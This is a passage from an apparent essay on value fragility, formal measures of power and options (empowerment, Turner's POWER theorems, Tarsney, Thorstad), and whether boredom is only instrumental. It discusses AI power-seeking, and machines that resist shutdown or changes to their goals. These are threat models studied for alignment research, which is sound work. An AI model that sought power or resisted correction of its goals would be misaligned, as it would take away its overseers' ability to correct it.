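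Grace also argued that an error in a machine's goal may be final if the machine takes over the world abruptly. But if machines only gradually become a large part of how the world works, people can keep changing them. The outcome then depends on how hard the error pushes the world in a bad direction compared with how quickly people can correct it.

The theorem about omissions supports her here because it assumes that the designer sets the goal once and never changes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if people can regularly change the goal or switch the machine off. If the machine may waste resources freely, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, since it might destroy something precious for a tiny gain. If it gives things up only when its goal benefits, people can do better by telling it to pursue whichever attributes currently offer them the most for the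 resources used, and revising the goal as those attributes change. This guarantees an improvement as long as the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its goal. A machine pursuing its present goal may have reason to prevent such changes.

As another remedy, they suggest having the machine keep the present level of every attribute left out of its goal. Any gain in its score would then be a real gain for people. But the machine would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down.

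Turner later complained that people in this debate often argue past each other. Fragility, he said, measures how sensitive the outcome is to small changes in a goal, which depends on the circumstances in which the goal is pursued. Someone who imagines one unstoppable maximizer will say that value is fragile, and someone who imagines many machines in a society that keeps adjusting them will say that it isn't, but they may disagree only about which situation is coming.

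### Whether other people's values would be ruinous too

Carlsmith points out that the argument from Goodhart's law, which isn't specific to machines, would also put humans in conflict with each other. He considers any two agents whose values would still differ slightly after careful reflection, and calls value fragile if we should expect a future that one of them optimizes intensely to be worth little by the other's standards. People's values certainly differ slightly. If they would still differ after reflection, the argument implies that almost anyone else's ideal future would be nearly worthless to you.

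Some human disagreements suggest that a small difference in values can ruin an outcome. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians mainly want to prevent suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and often belong to the same online communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about the best kind of pleasure, and each might regard the other's universe as a waste.

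The argument also implies that you couldn't trust your own later self with the future, because your values may change a little when you fall in love or read a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of people, given that much power, would do far better than paperclips. If he is right, slight differences in values are not always ruinous, and anyone who says they are ruinous in a machine has to explain why machines are different. The explanation may be that a machine's values would differ more from ours, since humans share bodies, genes and ways of growing up. But then the argument is no longer that any slight difference is enough to ruin the outcome.

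Carlsmith also mentions some values that are clearly not fragile with respect to each other. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied by a paperclip maximizer. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe full of staples. And if one agent cares even slightly about what another wants, and the other needs only modest resources, the first can give the other most of what it wants while sacrificing very little.

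Carlsmith doubts the common intuition that fragility would matter less if power were spread among many agents. Suppose a thousand agents divide the universe between them and none has quite your values. If each optimizes its share intensely, and value is fragile, then every share is worth little to you, and so is the whole. The agents might instead bargain until they behave like a single agent with a combined goal, but that goal wouldn't be yours either. Sharing power would help you if one of the thousand had your values, though this is unlikely if even small differences matter.

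It would also help if the agents respected each other's independence. Agents who want their neighbours to run their own part of the universe as they like could cooperate to protect that arrangement. Their values would not be fragile in Carlsmith's sense, at least for anyone given a part to run. It is an open question whether people would keep this respect after long reflection.

### How much of the best possible future survives

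Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how many of the futures open to humanity would be nearly as good as the best ones. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two, and they call any future at least that good "mostly great".

They imagine a future in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, with no war and hardly any suffering, even among animals. They argue that this future could still miss most of the value it could have had. The people in it might own conscious computer programs and treat them as equipment. Or their descendants might fill other planets with machines in permanent bliss, which a hedonist would welcome but anyone who values friendship and knowledge would consider a great waste. Everyone alive at the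 time could be satisfied with either arrangement.

To explain how one flaw can remove so much value, they suggest that value may come from multiplying several factors. In their toy model, each future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of several independent factors, and its value is the product of those scores. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while one better than 99.9 percent is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures are worth even half that much.

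Most of this comes from the decision to multiply. If one averages the same five scores instead, about 69 percent of futures reach half of the corresponding top figure. The model therefore illustrates how great futures could be rare, but we can't use it to determine whether they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying with an example from individual lives. Someone with loving friends and plenty of money who suffers from severe depression may be much closer to an average life than to the best one. This is good evidence that one flaw can remove much of a life's value, but not that it can remove all of it, since an average life is still worth living.

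Their other argument is about scale. On some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal civilization that never left the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value it could have. Other views put an upper limit on value, which a smaller civilization might come close to reaching. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of these views are also hard to satisfy. If good and bad things count separately, for example, devoting even a very small share of resources to bad things can make a future fall far short.

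A future can have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best possible one and still be far better than Yudkowsky's "almost nothing of worth". Moorhouse made this point in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, where he warned that a figure like 0.00001 can make a future sound barren or hollow. Our own world without any harm or pain might get a figure like that, yet it would be a wonderful place to live. Someone can therefore accept that great futures are a narrow target and still reject fragility as Yudkowsky described it.

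Even a narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. The companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), compares this to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Likewise, people might reach a great future if most of them came to agree on what is good and wanted to bring it about. Failing that, those with the right view might still get much of what they wanted by bargaining with everyone else.

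Forethought, the research organisation that published both essays, doubts that widespread agreement is likely. People with different moral views agree about a lot today because they need the same things first. A hedonist wants to cure diseases because illness is unpleasant, and someone who thinks that well-being means getting what you want favours it because illness disrupts people's plans. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the two will have less in common. The hedonist may want to design lives of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. The essay compares them to two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

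MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. The arguments about agreement and bargaining raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, and after studying them more closely he settled on 5 to 10 percent. These figures are his own judgement, not results from the toy model.

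## How options and power are measured

Anyone who thinks people want only to keep their options open has to explain what counts as an option, and when one situation offers more options than another. Counting the things a person could do next isn't enough. A phone lets someone dial ten billion different ten-digit numbers, but almost everyone would rather have three job offers. Two more careful measures matter most here: empowerment, which comes from information theory, and POWER, which comes from reinforcement learning and is written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

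### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a goal that would suit any animal or robot. They had noticed that very different agents head for situations in which they could do many things if they wanted to. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and a good Othello player tries to have many moves available.

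To measure this, they treat an agent's actions as a message sent through the world to the agent's own senses. Mutual information is how much you learn, on average, about the message sent by seeing the message received. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose you can see a lamp but not the person at the switch, who is equally likely to choose on or off. If the lamp always matches the switch, you learn 1 bit by looking at it, because you know which they chose. If it flickers at random whatever they do, you learn nothing. If it shows the opposite of their choice one time in ten, you learn 0.53 bits.

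The formula for mutual information is

I(A; S) = sum of p(a) × p(s given a) × log₂ [ p(s given a) / p(s) ]

Here *a* is a sequence of actions and *s* is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The sum covers every pair of *a* and *s*. The fraction divides the probability of *s* after *a* by the overall probability of *s*. If the actions don't change that probability, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

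Mutual information also depends on how the person uses the switch. If they always leave it on, the mutual information between switch and lamp is zero, even though they could have turned it off. Empowerment is therefore the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the next *n* actions could produce. It measures how much an agent could affect its surroundings, even if it never does.

In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about in *n* steps. For example, suppose an agent on a square grid can sense its own position and has five moves: one square in each of the four directions, or staying put. In the open, it can reach any of 13 squares in two steps, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits. In the corner of a walled grid, it can reach only 6, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits. There are 25 possible sequences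 of two moves in both cases, but sequences that end on the same square count only once.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid and looked five steps ahead. Far from the box, the agent can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Beside a box that it can't move, its empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits because the box blocks some routes. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can choose where the box ends up as well as where it goes. But if the agent can't sense the box, being able to push it doesn't increase its empowerment.

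In a maze of 100 cells, an agent can reach 85 cells in ten moves from the best starting points, but fewer than 25 from the worst. Adding a predator would change these figures, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect and its empowerment is therefore zero. An agent that maximized empowerment would avoid being eaten without needing a separate fear of death. Reducing human values to options would require this kind of simplification. Klyubin and colleagues hope to explain other tendencies in the same way, such as moving towards light or keeping body temperature steady, but their grid and maze don't test this. They also note that evolution could select creatures for their empowerment without the creatures knowing about it. That would support the claim about where values come from, but it wouldn't settle what the creatures want.

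### Where empowerment goes wrong

An agent can raise its empowerment without gaining any control worth having. If it gestures in front of a mirror or shouts into a canyon with a good echo, each action produces a different sight or sound. Suppose a screen shows the last ten keys pressed on a 32-key keyboard. Looking ten key presses ahead, the typist has an empowerment of 50 bits. A walker on the open grid would have to look nearly 24 million steps ahead to match that. The typist controls nothing except the screen, but an agent that wanted only empowerment would have a strong reason to stay at the keyboard.

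The measure also requires someone to choose how many steps to look ahead, and Turner and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary. For example, a bus might alternate between a central station and any one of three villages, with the passenger choosing the village. Starting from the station, she can be in any of the three villages after one trip, but after two she is always back at the station. Her empowerment is 1.58 bits for one trip, zero for two and 1.58 again for three, and it keeps alternating however far ahead she looks.

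Their other objection is that empowerment depends only on where the agent can end up, not on what happens along the way. Suppose one restaurant offers two set menus, soup followed by cake or salad followed by fruit. Another has the same four dishes but lets diners combine either starter with either dessert. If a diner's sensors register only the dish in front of her, both restaurants give her an empowerment of 1 bit, whether she looks one course ahead or two. But someone who wants soup and then fruit can get it only in the second restaurant. Turner and colleagues grant that measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of events could fix this.

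### POWER

Turner and colleagues start instead from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They imagine drawing a goal at random, work out how well an agent could achieve it from its present position, and average the result over many such goals. The definition is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V(R, s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here *s* is the agent's present state, γ is its discount rate, and *R* is a goal, which assigns a reward to every state. *V* is the agent's attainable utility for that goal. The formula averages over goals drawn from a chosen distribution. It subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change it. The weights on all later rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives an average reward per step.

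Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. If it can either stay there or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4, and with a million it is 0.999999. Extra options soon add very little POWER, but doubling the number of options always adds one bit of empowerment.

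POWER also differs between the restaurants. If each dish has a random value between 0 and 1 and the diner doesn't discount the second course, the best set menu gives her 1.23 on average, and a free choice of both courses gives her 1.33.

POWER responds more to losses an agent can't undo than to ones it can, such as being in a corner of the grid. If an agent can step back and forth between two squares, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two squares differs by at most 1 − γ. At a discount rate of 0.99, each step therefore changes POWER by at most 0.01. A patient agent can soon walk out of a corner, so its POWER there is only slightly lower than in the open, while its two-step empowerment is more than one bit lower.

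Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment because it gives sensible results in cases like the bus and the restaurants, and because it takes account of the agent's discount rate. But both measures count buying the winning lottery ticket as something you can do, because some sequence of actions leads to it, even though you have no way of knowing which ticket to buy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem with POWER and suggest replacing the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows.

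They illustrate this with a world that has five possible endings. If rewards are again drawn evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 in this revised sense. Once it has learned how to reach three of the endings, its POWER is 3/4, and when it can reach all five it is 5/6. An agent can therefore gain options just by learning, without any change in the world. Two people in the same situation may have very different options, so a theory of human motives has to use the revised version.

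### Why most goals favour keeping options

POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being in a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore shuffled rewards between states to express the idea that such goals are exceptional.

Suppose an agent can go left to a single dead end, or right to a place where it can choose between two dead ends. A goal assigns rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three dead ends. In four of the six possible assignments, the best dead end is on the right. The same is true for any three different rewards. Whenever left is the better choice, swapping its reward with either of the others makes right better.

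The theorem generalizes this. Suppose the agent's options after going right include a copy of all its options after going left, with the states relabelled, and that it can reach the states on each side only by choosing that side now. Then, for any goal and any discount rate, at least as many shuffled versions of that goal favour right as favour left. If going right also adds something that is uniquely best for some goal, the same claim with left and right swapped no longer holds. "Most goals" here means most shuffled versions of a goal, not most of the goals that anyone has or is likely to have.

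A related result applies to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost ends the game when it catches the player. If the ghost is to the left, going somewhere else is best under most reward functions, because a living player can still continue in thousands of different ways. This holds even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

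The best plans don't always lead to states with more POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. For two thirds of goals, the best move is the one that leads to less POWER.

All of this assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely and an agent that always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues say that real tasks rarely meet these assumptions, and that their results don't prove that very intelligent machines would seek power.

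### Options without goals

Two other proposals leave out goals. In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed the theory of causal entropic forces. They measured the variety of paths a physical system could follow over a fixed period, and imagined a force that pushes the system in whatever direction increases that variety fastest. In one of their simulations, this force swung a pole upright on a moving cart and kept it balanced, though no one had set that as a goal. An upright pole can go on to move in more ways than a hanging one.

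Turner objects that this reverses cause and effect. A hiker looking for shelter may stay near a crossroads while she doesn't know which path leads to the hut. Once she finds the hut, she goes inside, whereas an entropic force would pull her back to the crossroads. She kept her options open to help her find shelter, and she gives them up when they are no longer useful.

An agent could still want options for their own sake. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an agent could seek power because it has a drive for empowerment, as well as because power helps it collect rewards. They imagine an agent choosing between a region where it has a lot of control and one where it has little, with the same short-term reward in both. A pure reward-seeker might be indifferent, while an agent with a drive for empowerment would choose more control. The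 paper is purely theoretical, and this choice would not tell us much about a real creature, because a far-sighted reward-seeker would also choose more control if it thought later rewards might depend on it. A better test would be whether the creature still wanted control after learning that it would bring no further reward.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner discussed an imaginary agent beside a conveyor belt of sushi. If the agent does nothing, the sushi falls off the end. Turner thinks that an agent trying to maximize its power, or even just to maintain it, would stop the sushi from falling, though nobody had asked it to. An agent that wanted only to keep its options would not eat the sushi unless eating it left more options than keeping it, whereas most people want options partly so that they can use them.

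The maximum occupancy principle of Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it values varied action itself, not just the ability to act. Under this principle, an agent tries to make its future path through actions and states as varied as possible, with later variety usually counting for less. Food and other rewards are only means to this. An animal eats, for example, because it couldn't move if it starved. Most theories of motivation instead treat action as a means to reward.

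However, the theory has its own version of the keyboard problem. Someone who spends an afternoon typing random letters follows one of an enormous number of possible paths, but few people would call that a rich afternoon. To explain why, the theory would have to specify which kinds of variety matter.

### What follows from power being useful

The theorems about POWER are formal versions of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as survival and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that because these means would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that the means may be useful for many goals but questions whether it follows that agents are likely to pursue them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points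 out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

Thorstad's main target is a much stronger claim, which he thinks some arguments about the dangers of AI need. According to this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he considers the reply that machines will want power because their goals will differ from ours. He grants that training can go wrong. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore chests. But he thinks that a small difference between a machine's goals and ours isn't enough for disaster, and that more capable systems make fewer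 such mistakes. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal is evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the opportunity.

Thorstad's criticism of the theorems themselves is more relevant to human values. He argues that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on shuffled versions of that goal. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these four actions would make insulting, mugging or murdering her the best choice, but this gives us no reason to expect a decent person to hurt her.

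Natural selection also favored some goals over others, so human goals weren't assigned by shuffling. A creature that found starvation as rewarding as we find eating would have left no descendants. The theorems can explain why people with many different aims all avoid prison and save money, but they don't show how much any particular person wants options, or whether that person wants them for their own sake.

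Thorstad also reports a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. If we assume very little about who designs an agent, we can expect it to favour only a few things, such as preserving its options, preserving its current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow adds that a bias towards preserving options isn't a bias towards making them as secure as possible. It also doesn't clearly give an agent a reason to disempower other people, since disempowering them would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

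Thorstad's most damaging example against any attempt to count options is a place he calls Dreamland. In Turner's worlds, shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shuffled goals favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with a huge network of states. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the same theorem, most goals then favour entering Dreamland and staying there.

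If defenders of the theorem accept this conclusion, they must also accept that there is an easy way to keep a dangerous machine harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, they are judging states by the differences the agent cares about rather than by their number. They can then no longer infer that the agent will avoid being shut down merely because shutdown is one state among many.

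Dreamland poses the same problem for POWER that the keyboard posed for empowerment, because each offers a vast number of distinguishable possibilities that nobody has any reason to want. With POWER, we can avoid the problem in both cases by choosing a distribution of goals in which no goal depends on the hundredth sheep or the tenth letter. But choosing that distribution well requires knowing what the agent might care about.

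### When options cannot be ranked

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows that this difficulty doesn't come from the details of Turner's formula. Tarsney describes a choice as a tree of decisions and chance events with a finite number of outcomes. Each position in the tree gives an agent access to a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. He defines power as access to a wider range of lotteries, then asks what an agent would choose if we knew almost nothing about its goals. He assumes only that the agent maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, that no possible goal has been ruled out, and that swapping the outcomes' utilities gives an equally likely goal.

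If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the additional lotteries let the agent improve its chances whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and would run at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually comes close to meeting this condition, because a living agent can normally do nothing and get roughly what would have happened if it had died. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it.

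Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves a negative result about such choices. Suppose a lottery will send a traveller to one of ten towns, and she can have one of two passes. The first lets her strike out one town, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in nine. The second raises the chance of one town to one in four, leaving each of the others with one in twelve. Which pass is better for her depends on where she would be happy. If she would be happy anywhere except one town, striking it out guarantees that she will be happy, while the second pass leaves a one-in-twelve risk that she won't be. If she would be happy in only one town, the first pass gives her an 11 percent chance of getting there, while using the second pass on that town gives her 25 percent.

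Neither pass gives more power to both kinds of traveller. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will tend to choose unless we know more about their goals. We can still score each pass by making an assumption about those goals. If a traveller's liking for each town is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, striking out the worst town gives her 0.55 on average and boosting the best gives her 0.57. But boosting's small advantage comes from that assumption. If most travellers disliked only one town, striking out would give the higher average.

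Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find this attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. Gaining this power needn't take power away from anyone else. In a group of friends so deferential that each would accept any pizza another suggested, everyone has absolute power over the toppings. People who want different things and won't give way have to compete for it. Tarsney adds that convergence may be a fairly poor guide to what agents will do in a complex world, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking it may mean giving up a quiet private life.

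Most ordinary human choices add some options and remove others. A woman who moves to a city has more jobs and concerts to choose from, but she can no longer walk to her parents' house or keep a horse. To decide whether she has more options overall, we have to know how much the jobs, the parents and the horse matter. A defender of the reduction can supply that information by choosing a distribution of goals that reflects what people care about. But then the formula for options is no longer short, because it contains something like Frankena's list.

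The defender could instead weigh all goals equally, which takes only a few words to specify. But if people valued options in that way, they would find Dreamland attractive, and they don't. A better reply counts only the needs our ancestors could expect to have, such as food, safety, mates and allies. That distribution might be fairly simple, and it could explain why natural selection gave people many of the values they have. But this would support only the origin claim.

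## The argument that boredom is only a means

Novelty looks like one of the easiest items on Frankena's list to explain as a means to something else. The explanation has three steps:

1. An agent that keeps repeating itself stops learning, and may never find out that a better method exists.
2. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making scientific discoveries or building spaceships, will do badly if it gets stuck like this, so a capable one will avoid it.
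3. Any such agent will therefore come to dislike repetition, whether or not its makers told it to.

If this is right, the makers of a machine could forget to include boredom without creating a mind that replays one experience forever. The conclusion that human boredom is only a means also requires the premise that our boredom is the same thing as the machine's, or a rough copy of it.

In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong defended the whole argument, including its extra premise. On this view, boredom is a basic drive of almost any system with goals, and in nature it signals to an animal that it has used up the local opportunities. Human boredom approximates the boredom a perfectly efficient searcher would have. The contributor gave the example of a gold-mining machine, which would never get bored of digging holes but would get bored of unproductive scientific research.

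The example better supports the opposing view. A person who had dug holes for ten thousand years would be desperate to stop, however much gold came out of them. A future run by the machine would contain many holes and no unprofitable science, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared.

Another contributor argued that boredom approximates the best possible way to explore. The contributor compared it to a Lévy flight, in which a searcher makes many short moves and occasionally a very long one, and said that fruit flies and the coast guard both search this way because it is mathematically optimal. On this view, a superintelligent machine would come closer to the ideal and so would have better boredom than ours. But how well a Lévy flight works depends on what the searcher already knows and how the targets are scattered. Even a perfect search method also gives no one a reason to keep searching;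 the coast guard, for example, stops once it has found the boat.

Sotala's version, in the discussion under TurnTrout's post, is about safety more than learning, since looping does nothing to help an agent avoid catastrophes.

All three versions infer what an agent wants from what it does. The essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes three things people call curiosity: behaviours that help an agent understand the world, a drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours in us, and something we enjoy and care about for its own sake. An agent may need the behaviours without having the drive or the enjoyment.

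Someone made much the same objection in 2011, asking whether an efficient machine would also feel hunger whenever it needed fuel. The defender of the argument answered that the machines' feelings didn't matter, only whether they would create a dull future, which depends on what they do. This answer is fair, and it means the argument can succeed without showing that machines get bored, provided that useful exploration would produce the kind of variety people want.

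### Exploring early and repeating afterwards

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying untested actions to learn about them, and exploitation means repeating the best action known. An agent that doesn't know everything has to divide its time between the two. Yudkowsky accepted this in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) but denied that an ideal agent would divide its time the way a bored human does.

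He imagined how a paperclip maximizer would go about it. At first it would put a lot of resources into looking for better ways to harvest stars and bend wire. As the search turned up smaller improvements, it would search less and make more paperclips, always by the best method it had found so far. Eventually it would use one method over and over. This wouldn't bore it, and given its goal, it wouldn't be making a mistake.

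The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives another example in the chapter *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*. A superintelligence with a billion galaxies wants to eat as many cheesecakes as possible, weighted by how good they are, and can find out how good a cheesecake is only by trying it. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. Once the expected improvements from new recipes became tiny, it would turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake and eat those until the end of time.

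Such a mind can decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it learns something than if it doesn't. It can allow for surprises by investigating idly now and then, like the planner in *Thou Art Godshatter*. It might even explore better than people do. For most of history people were satisfied with stories that explained lightning as Thor's anger, and many students today find the far more useful mathematical explanation dull.

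*If Anyone Builds It* also considers whether a mind that explored by calculation would choose to give itself curiosity. People open car doors to get into cars. A pill that made you delighted every time you opened a car door wouldn't help you buy groceries, and it might distract you from buying them. A machine would have as little reason to make itself enjoy discoveries it was already making.

One reader replied to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that a machine has to become superintelligent before it can plan its exploration so well. The reply has some merit. During training, a built-in drive to explore is a very effective addition to other rewards, so the machines people actually build may well have one. The supplement grants something similar, that language models may come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. But a drive that arises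 this way would suit the conditions of the machine's training, and there is no particular reason for it to match ours.

Those conditions could be very unlike an animal's. Another reader pointed out that curiosity is useful only in surroundings that are new enough to reward learning but predictable enough for the lessons to apply later. The creature must also be able to remember what it learns and live long enough to use it. Kittens play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into their brains, whereas a robot cat could receive a copy. A large fleet of robots that pooled their experience could even explore very well if each robot acted fanatically on a different theory of the world until the robot succeeded or broke.

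### What people want instead

Yudkowsky thinks that people want a steady supply of novelty at a middle level for its own sake. Things like breathing and cell division are below that level, and they have to repeat so that anything interesting can happen. Thinking and changing one's mind in the light of evidence are above it, and they are general enough to leave room for endless variety. Nobody should want to get bored of those. For example, a scientist's life would not be richer if she grew tired of evidence and believed whatever she read on an internet forum.

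To illustrate the upper level, Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program. Every game seems different to it, with new opponents and new positions. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and sees the same routine evaluate a position, sort the possible moves and pick the best one, over and over. Yudkowsky admits to a small, unreasonable fear that understanding intelligence would have the same effect on him. He doesn't expect it to, and notes that knowing roughly how learning works hasn't made him bored with learning.

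At the middle level, something is novel if we can learn something from it that earlier insights don't already cover. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever is repetitive, even if a few pixels change colour each time. Yudkowsky offers this as an account of how boredom ought to work in the long run. He expects our actual boredom to depend on cruder cues, such as how predictable a sight is or how much effort a task seems to take.

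A machine could want novelty for its own sake and still have the wrong idea of what counts as the same. If aliens found a slightly different shade of blue refreshing, most of their civilization would look to us like one activity repeated endlessly. If they got bored much more easily than we do, they would give up every game before they got good at it. A general need to explore doesn't determine what an agent will find repetitive or how quickly it will get bored.

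### Two slot machines

A small calculation shows why an ideal optimizer might stop exploring. One slot machine pays 0.6 on every pull. There is a 10 percent chance that a second machine always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays 0. The agent wants the largest total from its remaining pulls.

The agent can learn which kind the second machine is by pulling it once. That pull pays 0.1 on average instead of 0.6, so the agent gives up 0.5. In return, it has a 10 percent chance of gaining an extra 0.4 on every later pull, which is worth 0.04 per pull on average. The agent needs 13 later pulls to make up the loss, so the trial is worthwhile only if it has at least 14 pulls left, counting the trial itself. With 14 left, it can expect a total of 8.42 if it tries the second machine and 8.40 if it doesn't. With 13 left, it can expect 7.78 if it tries the second machine and 7.80 if it doesn't.

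After the trial, the agent has nothing more to learn, so it plays the better machine for all its remaining pulls, however many there are. A longer future gives it more reason to explore at the start, but doesn't make the exploration last longer.

The agent's patience also matters. If it can pull forever but discounts later rewards, trying the second machine is worthwhile only if its discount factor is above about 0.926. At 0.9, it would play only the first machine forever.

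Yudkowsky wonders whether people put up with more repetition as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover. If so, they resemble the agent whose pulls are running out. That would be only weak evidence for the reduction, because a genetic drive for novelty could also fade with age without anyone weighing up the years they have left.

The result changes if the payoffs can change. Suppose that after every pull there is a 1 percent chance that somebody secretly replaces the second machine with a new one, which again has a 10 percent chance of being good. An agent that has just found that the second machine is bad shouldn't try it again at once. But after 66 pulls of the first machine, the chance that the second is good has risen to nearly 5 percent. A good machine lasts for 111 pulls on average before a bad one replaces it, which makes it worth about 44 more than the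 first machine would pay over the same period. A 5 percent chance of that gain is worth more than the 0.6 the agent risks by trying.

An agent that wants the highest long-run average payoff should therefore go back to the second machine about once every 66 pulls, indefinitely. If the chance of a replacement were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, it should go back about once every 5,500 pulls. So Yudkowsky's picture of exploring first and repeating afterwards depends on the world not changing.

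Even so, this agent isn't much like a bored person. It pulls the same lever thousands of times between trials of the second machine, and when the second machine pays, the agent stays there until the payments stop. If the second machine had a lamp that lit up whenever the machine was good, the agent would never again try it while the lamp was off, because it explored only to learn what the lamp now shows.

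### Whether the world runs out of things to learn

How far an ideal agent would differ from us therefore depends partly on whether it could ever learn everything useful. The contributor who defended the argument in 2011 thought it couldn't do so soon, because almost any ambitious agent would want to spread through the galaxy, and experiments on how best to do that would take a very long time. The defender of Lévy flights suggested that a paperclip maximizer might also run into undecidable problems, which no single procedure can solve in every case. If so, it would never run out of interesting mathematics.

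One critic replied that a problem that is unsolvable in general may never get in an agent's way, because the agent can handle the cases it meets or work around them. The critic also said that beginners at a game have few coherent strategies and good players have many, but that the number shrinks again as players approach perfection, because most strategies turn out to be inferior. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces left, and the moves show none of the ideas that make chess beautiful. The video game *Elden Ring* was designed to occupy skilled players for many hours, yet a player who knows the right glitches can finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through doors and twitching on the spot.

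Games have fixed rules, though, and usually a fixed opponent. If other intelligent beings were competing for the same galaxies, the maximizer would have to keep inventing things to stay ahead of them. Its rivals would keep changing, so it could never finish exploring. Nobody knows whether the universe would present this kind of competition or a fixed problem that the maximizer could eventually master.

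Even if it is an arms race and exploration never ends, that wouldn't guarantee the variety that people want. The cheesecake eater needs only one galaxy in a billion for its experiments, which could continue forever while it fills the other galaxies with identical cheesecakes. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game over and over, while machines without consciousness search for a better game. Their civilization never stops exploring, but nobody in it has a new experience unless the machines find something better.

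The second step of the reductive argument therefore holds for agents in a changing world, but the third fails even for them. An agent that explores because exploring is useful will explore only as much as its goal requires, and only in areas relevant to that goal.

### When nothing useful is left to find

The argument about machines doesn't settle what people want. We can test whether our own dislike of repetition is only a means as we did in the chocolate story, by taking away everything that variety is supposed to bring.

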